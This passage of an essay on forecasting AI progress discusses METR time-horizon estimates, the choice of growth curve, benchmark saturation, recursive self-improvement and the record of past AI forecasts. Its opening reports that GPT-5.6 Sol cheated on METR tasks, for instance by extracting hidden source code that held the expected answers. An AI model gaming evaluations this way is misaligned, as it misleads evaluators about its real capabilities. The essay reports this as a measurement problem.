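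In June 2026, METR (2026) got three incompatible estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

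The working month was therefore almost four doublings away, just over one doubling away, or already passed, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR considered none of the three values robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but a forecaster cannot use it as new evidence for the trend.

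METR has since relied more on other tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

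The choice of data also affected METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) plots a capability index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with various subsets of the data and various lines, and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well. Both readings include some acceleration, but they differ on how much. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

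### The choice of curve

So far every date has assumed exponential growth. Many processes that look exponential at first follow a logistic, or S-shaped, curve instead and level off at a ceiling. (METR's formula for a single model's success rate is also S-shaped, but that concerns tasks of different lengths, and here we are concerned with growth over time.) If *E* is the exponential that the logistic curve follows at the start and *L* is the ceiling, the height of the logistic curve is

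*y* = *E*/(1 + *E*/*L*)

Dividing both sides by *E* and rearranging gives

*y*/*E* = 1 − *y*/*L*

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in measurements that may be off by a factor of two. At half its ceiling, it is only one doubling behind, or about three months at the fastest of METR's rates.

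The growth rate also falls to a fraction 1 − *y*/*L* of its initial value, so halfway to the ceiling *L* the doubling time would be twice as long as at the start. A forecaster who follows several generations of models would eventually notice this slowdown. METR reported no sign that growth in horizons was slowing, which is evidence against a ceiling close to current levels but almost no evidence about one ten or a hundred times higher.

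The table shows what this means for the working month. Each curve passes through Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and starts with a doubling time of 88.6 days.

| Curve | Gap below the exponential in November 2025 | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | February 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 0.5% | March 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 200 hours | 2.7% | September 2027 |
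| Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | 5.3% | Never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | None | November 2026 |

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that it has seen no slowdown, which makes the curve "a poor fit". This is too strong, because a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would fit just as well as an exponential. The better reason is that small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available. A forecaster who believes in a ceiling therefore has to estimate its height from something else, such as limits on electricity, money or training data. Someone who extends the exponential also assumes that any ceiling is well above her target.

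The last row of the table is a faster-than-exponential curve. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to curves of this kind. If the first doubling takes 88.6 days and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

88.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 88.6/(1 − 0.9) = 886 days

The horizon would become infinite in April 2028. That date does not depend on the starting horizon. If Opus 4.5's horizon had been 32 minutes instead of 320, but the first doubling still took 88.6 days, the date would be the same.

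The blogger titotal made this kind of objection to the *AI 2027* model in 2025, arguing that its early dates came largely from the assumed form of the curve and depended very little on how capable models were, and that the curve fit the historical record poorly. The authors accepted some corrections but defended the general shape, arguing that if AI can eventually do tasks of any length that people can do, its 50% horizon will be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. That is a good argument that growth in this measure must speed up at some point if AI ever becomes that capable, but it does not show that the speed-up has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right figure.

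One of the *AI 2027* curves has already turned out too steep. In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, and another commenter replied that the faster-than-exponential curve reached four hours by the end of that year. In April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on record was still an hour and a half. A less steep faster-than-exponential curve could still fit these results.

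METR's original work found that an exponential fitted models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Later models complicate this result. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is fitted to a more recent period. Continuous acceleration would produce this pattern, but over so few years, so would a switch around 2024 from one exponential to a faster one. The two explanations give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for 2030.

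### Forecasting from computing power

A forecaster could choose between curves with more confidence if she knew what was driving the growth. If longer horizons came mainly from more computing power in training, she could plot horizons against computing power instead of dates, and separately estimate how much computing power companies will be able to afford. If spending slowed, she could then predict slower growth in horizons before it appeared in METR's series.

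Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to build a forecast partly this way and concluded that public data could not support it. He collected data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026, but only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies with closed models have mostly stopped disclosing compute, and he found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon in his data. A line fitted to the seven systems can't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or training data, because all of these improved together.

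Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. A flaw in METR's tasks or marking could affect all 52 at once, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend. He attributes this reliance on METR to a shortage of other long-running measurement programmes, not to a fault of METR's.

This single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the author chose the 62 systems himself. The 73% depends heavily on what he included, and someone who collected more results from other benchmarks would get a lower figure. The finding about compute is harder to dismiss, because it mostly reflects what companies publish and which models METR tests.

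Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its tasks. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models were about 1.2 times as large in the new version, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If differences across the whole series grew by the same factor, the doubling time would shorten by about a sixth without any change in the models. He estimated that reliably detecting a 10% increase in these differences would require about 31 models measured with both versions.

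### What a given height means

A forecaster who has the right data and the right curve, and knows exactly when a model will reach 167 hours, still does not know how that model will affect research, jobs or security. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that this is the main weakness of extrapolation. The page accepts that a line which has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers can project perplexity forward, but until they build the system, nobody can say what level of perplexity corresponds to a given skill at chess, let alone to the ability to kill everyone.

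METR's measure is easier to interpret than perplexity because its unit is human working time. But it uses the time needed by someone like a new hire, who lacks the background knowledge of a person already in the job, and the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the original work's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

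OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at research tasks that the company's own researchers needed done. It estimates that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

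Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He calculates that, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google's agents, he puts the figure at about nine minutes. Estimates that extend METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than those estimates predict.

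Both accounts can be roughly right. If we put OpenAI's two success rates for each month into METR's formula, using the middle of each range of task lengths, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The exact values are unreliable because each curve is based on only two success rates. But they suggest that agents became much better at succeeding sometimes on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A forecaster therefore has to choose a level of reliability as well as a task length. An employer might accept 50% if it can check the results, but might need far more than 80% if it can't.

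The best reply to the threshold problem is that, under exponential growth, even a large error in the threshold moves the forecast date relatively little. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will transform software research at a horizon of 167 hours but could be wrong by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so her mistake would move the date by about ten months at METR's fastest rate and 21 months at its slowest. Naam himself observes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. She can therefore spread her probability over a range of thresholds and still have an informative, though wider, forecast.

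Some evidence suggests that this works beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. On that evidence, computer use was five to seven doublings behind software and would reach software's current level after a roughly constant delay.

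But the reply fails where growth is slower. In the same study, Tesla's self-driving system improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gap takes eleven years to close. The reply also fails if the outcome depends on an ability that the tasks do not measure. METR's November update included a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Forecasters cannot fit a doubling time to a score that has stayed at zero, and that score does not show how far the models were from a useful design.

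Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to use forecasts without knowing the threshold in advance. A government can decide now which observations would make it revise its plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. The government still has to specify whose projects count and how often the AI must succeed, because AI systems could reach a horizon of several weeks on METR's tasks years before they reach it on the work companies need done.

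## Rapid change and evidence that goes out of date

A forecaster with too little data can wait for more, but waiting helps much less if the process behind the data is changing, because her older data then describe conditions that no longer exist. Such a change, called a structural break, can spoil a long record as easily as a short one.

The model of technology costs shows how much harm a break can do. Suppose a forecaster has *m* yearly changes, and the drift shifted by an amount *Δ* just before the last *j* of them. If she averages all *m* years, she misses the new drift by *Δ*(*m* − *j*)/*m* on average, and noise adds a variance of *K*²/*m*. If she keeps only the last *j* years, she removes the systematic error, but the variance rises to *K*²/*j*. Comparing the expected squared errors shows that she should discard the old years when

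*Δ*² > *K*² × *m*/(*j*(*m* − *j*))

A forecaster who has seven years of data, with a shift two years ago, should discard the first five years if the shift is larger than 0.84 times a typical year's noise. She has to estimate the shift by comparing the average of the last two years with the average of the first five, and the standard error of that difference is also 0.84 times a typical year's noise. A shift can therefore be large enough to make the old data harmful but too small to detect. If the shift equals a typical year's noise, she will need about twenty years of data from the new trend before the difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for a reliable result.

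Farmer and Lafond found that older data usually helped in forecasting the technologies they studied. In AI, however, some well-known evidence has lost much of its value within a year or two.

### METR's trial of coding tools

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on mature software projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

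The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even after finishing, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the design no longer worked. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

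Holding back tasks from a trial can distort its result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves no time on 50 of them and half the time on the other 50, an average saving of 25%. If she holds back 20 of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will measure a saving of only 19%. If better tools then save 90% of the time on the tasks they help with, the true average rises to 45%, but the measured one rises only to 34%. The error grows as the tools improve, even if she holds back the same number of tasks.

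The raw results showed AI reducing the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" about their size. Sceptics who still cite the earlier 19% slowdown are relying on tests of tools that have since been replaced, but the later figures don't establish a speedup either, because both intervals include no effect.

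Replacing the design is difficult. METR considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Questionnaires would avoid the problem, but in the first trial the developers' own estimates were wrong by almost 40 percentage points.

### How long hard benchmarks last

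Forecasters learn little from a benchmark while every model fails it or after the best models pass it, and the period in between has become short. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2027, because nobody had yet built tests hard enough to challenge those systems.

The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after launching it.

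The two percentages come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which had 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Because of these errors, some early models may have lost marks for correct answers. But if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were also faulty, and the best model of July 2025 got full credit for all of them, its score would still be below 50%.

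ARC-AGI-3 lasted an even shorter time. It consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model can remember. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats 62.7%, from its Standard harness, as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% score came from a harness that used memory features OpenAI designed.

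The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is large, even without the further gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, which does not reflect progress over time. In April, a sceptic could correctly say that the best AI models failed almost completely at puzzles that people solve, but by September this was false. The new scores did not show that AGI had arrived, and the foundation did not claim that they did. Second Thoughts gives the older example of language models that had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

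### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can still measure progress after individual tests saturate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about eight.

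In a separate analysis, Epoch AI linked faster growth on several measures to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Understanding AI dates OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to December 2024, several months after the fitted break. The fitted date is approximate, so the gap does not rule out the explanation. But a forecaster who is unsure what caused an acceleration will also be unsure how long it will last. Epoch adds that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

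For a long time, the data did not clearly show which rate applied. Epoch gave o1 a score of 142.3 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150, a rise of 7.7 points in eight months. That is about 11.5 points a year, halfway between the old rate and the new one. Epoch's data up to September 2026 showed a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate had lasted more than two years.

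By then, people were already arguing about another acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's revenue grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year. Much of that growth might have come from taking OpenAI's customers, and he suggested waiting another three to six months to see whether Anthropic could keep growing faster than OpenAI.

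### A feedback loop in AI research

The largest break from past trends that forecasters discuss would come from AI speeding up AI research. Better AI would find better ways to build AI, and the next models would find further improvements sooner. If this loop were strong enough, even a perfect fit to past data would give a poor forecast.

In their conversation with Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether this loop would work with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, apart from data that AI generates. Erdil described a loop that makes AI research many orders of magnitude more efficient before it fizzles out, compressing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence and gave such a loop a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years.

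Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. He expected companies to automate AI research fully in 2027, though perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and thought progress would then probably speed up a lot. He also expected present weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn, to disappear fairly quickly. Each step depends on the one before. For example, someone who gives full automation an 80% chance by a certain date must give the remaining steps at least a 62.5% chance, if automation happens, to reach 50% overall. Two people who differ only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different overall probabilities.

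Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would need to be. Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Progress in efficiency keeps speeding up, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, if

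*s* + *r* × *c* > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- *s* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the pace of further improvement. It is usually below 1, because ideas get harder to find.
- *r* is the effect of AI capabilities on that pace.
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on capabilities.

Suppose *s* and *c* are both 0.5. If *r* is 0.6, the total is 0.8. AI is helping with research, but by the time efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate will have fallen to 63% of the starting value. If *r* is 1.2, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate will have risen to 126% of the starting value by the same point. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but he left out the possibility that growth could slow even while AI helps with research.

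Using Epoch's index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point of capability raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research four times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive. The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own gains, which METR's trial gives good reason to doubt. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising recently, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

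A return can also fall. Cunningham and colleagues point out that shortages of human researchers, data or computing power for experiments could weaken the loop after it has started. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses methods that show their benefits only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might miss them.

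### Measurements from inside the companies

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public attempt to measure the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain.

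Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. Even if they were right, the company would not progress twelve times as fast, because some work would take as long as before. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would get done only about twice as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

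METR (2026) had already criticised a smaller survey in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration already under way.

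Even the figures published that autumn were soon out of date. Zvi recounts that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure for Anthropic's Haiku model was about 1.7, and METR's figure reached 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR acknowledged that the true speed-up might be smaller. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. And a doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI could still double the pace for a while with *s* and *c* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.6.

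*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, a self-amplifying loop can begin before any acceleration is visible, and fast progress can happen without one. Research can also become hard enough to end the loop. The pace of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether a loop has begun, so a forecaster has to measure the loop itself.

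Other figures from the companies mostly describe how much researchers use AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI data on the tenth of its researchers who used AI most. Their use of internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer. By August, Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. However, someone could spend seven times as much on agents without getting results seven times as fast.

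Patel thinks AI will improve quickly at AI research because researchers can check much of it automatically, for instance by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Cindy Wu argued that most of the work is choosing measures that AI cannot game. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he replies that a real improvement in learning should show up on many different measures, just as the transformer, invented for translation, turned out to work for text and images generally.

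This reply is reasonable for broad improvements, but it does not show that AI will find them as quickly as it finds ways to raise particular scores. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities, and Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI are a reason to treat the two separately.

### The effect on firm views

Someone who is nearly certain that AI will transform research within a year or two has to assume that a recent acceleration will continue or strengthen. The best evidence for that acceleration covers about a year at one company, and the best public estimate of the loop's strength is below the threshold. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in the result.

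People who are nearly certain that AI will change little usually point to things it has failed to do, but recently such failures haven't lasted long. If developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, or a model scored below 1% on a test in March 2026, that is weak evidence about what AI will do in 2028. Limits that would remain after several new models, such as the supply of electricity or the time experiments take, are better evidence for a sceptical forecast.

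Small disagreements about the rate of change become large ones about the future. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. If one forecaster thinks the yearly factor is 5 and another thinks it is 15, their estimates for five years ahead will differ by a factor of 243. Genewein and colleagues warn that under such growth a median may not be very informative for decisions, and that nobody knows when obstacles will begin to slow the automation of AI research.

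People on both sides have revised their views substantially. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. An earlier episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil as a guest, opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but anyone whose forecast has moved this much should expect it to move again, perhaps in the other direction.

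### Whether faster progress brings faster evidence

Rapid change may also help forecasters by settling questions sooner. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes a version of this argument in *Science and speculation* (2026). She agrees that AI is changing much faster than scientists can study it, and uses the broken developer trial as her example. But she notes that people once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and that the answers are now known. She thinks scientific consensus "could be dragged along at the speed of AI".

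The reply works best for questions about whether AI can do a particular thing. A new model can settle such a question on the day it comes out, and faster progress brings more new models. Studies of how AI affects people's work take months, however fast the models improve. METR's second trial took about six months from its start to the February report. Time horizons would double twice in that period at METR's fastest estimated rate, but less than once at its slowest. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, which was finishing new models during that time.

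Some disputes will reach a deadline soon. Suppose a reader trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally, and Erdil gives a 20% chance that AIs more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives 55%. The reader should raise her trust in Kokotajlo to 73% if such AIs arrive in time, or in Erdil to 64% if they don't. Either outcome would be useful evidence, but it would leave plenty of doubt about which of them understood the feedback loop better.

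If the loop is strong, the clearest evidence may also arrive too late to help. Forecasters would want to know its strength before progress visibly accelerated, but the data they need is inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic has commercial and safety reasons to refuse. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. Companies have more reason to keep such information private as it becomes more valuable, so faster progress could leave the public with less of the evidence it most needs.

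## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

People have made public forecasts about AI for about seventy years, so the deadlines for many of them have passed. The best-known early forecasts put human-level AI decades too soon. Forecasts made since 2021 have mostly been about scores on particular tests, and have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it.

### The predictions of the 1950s and 1960s

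In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone built one within a century, would take about 20 years, with a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

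In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a large collection of predictions about when AI would arrive. They found that people most often placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, and that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. These findings could be read to mean that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, and that any forecast of it should be trusted less.

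Muehlhauser (2016) read many of the early predictions in their original context for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and found that later writers often exaggerate it. For example, people often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

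The most extreme prediction may not be genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher the journalist had interviewed said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. The journalist also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Muehlhauser could not establish what Minsky expected at the time.

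A 1972 survey is better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. Almost three quarters therefore expected to wait more than 20 years, even near the height of the hype, and the largest group was right that it would take more than 50.

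After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said that the necessary breakthroughs would take five to 500 years, a range so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong but didn't help anyone plan. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders.

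Early forecasts show that leading AI researchers can be wrong by decades about their own field. They are much weaker evidence for discounting all forecasts by a fixed amount, because people remember the boldest predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He was also unsure whether the critics of the 1960s would have persuaded him at the time, though he guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have.

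### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started an AI forecasting contest. He asked professional forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

On MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests, the best score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat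 slower on recognising deliberately distorted images.

Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had published his own forecasts for the contest. He thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and its forecasters used software without the limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, the score AI reached in 2022.

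The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. If the developers had published it a day later, the forecasters would have scored much better without understanding AI any better, so a single year's result should be read cautiously.

Steinhardt (2023) included his own forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH score for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt acknowledged that two results cannot show that someone is well calibrated. But he and the Metaculus forecasters had seen the previous year's surprising results, and their new distributions were high and wide enough to contain the 2023 scores.

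One participant skipped the MMLU question because they had known the result of OpenAI's GPT-4 for months before the public did. Part of the public forecasters' error therefore came from not yet having information that already existed.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects in question, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the first answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

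| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups were surprised. The chance that all four outcomes would happen could not be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The outcomes were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them.

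Some superforecasters missed important news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although a model had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thought they had not accounted for that result. They raised their forecasts in the final stage.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

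Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. This fits Farmer and Lafond's results on costs, and it is a reason to ask anyone who predicts a departure from a trend over a few years what they know that the trend leaves out.

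### How far the error has changed direction

The institute's expert panel made some of the same mistakes in later surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Some members were much closer, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

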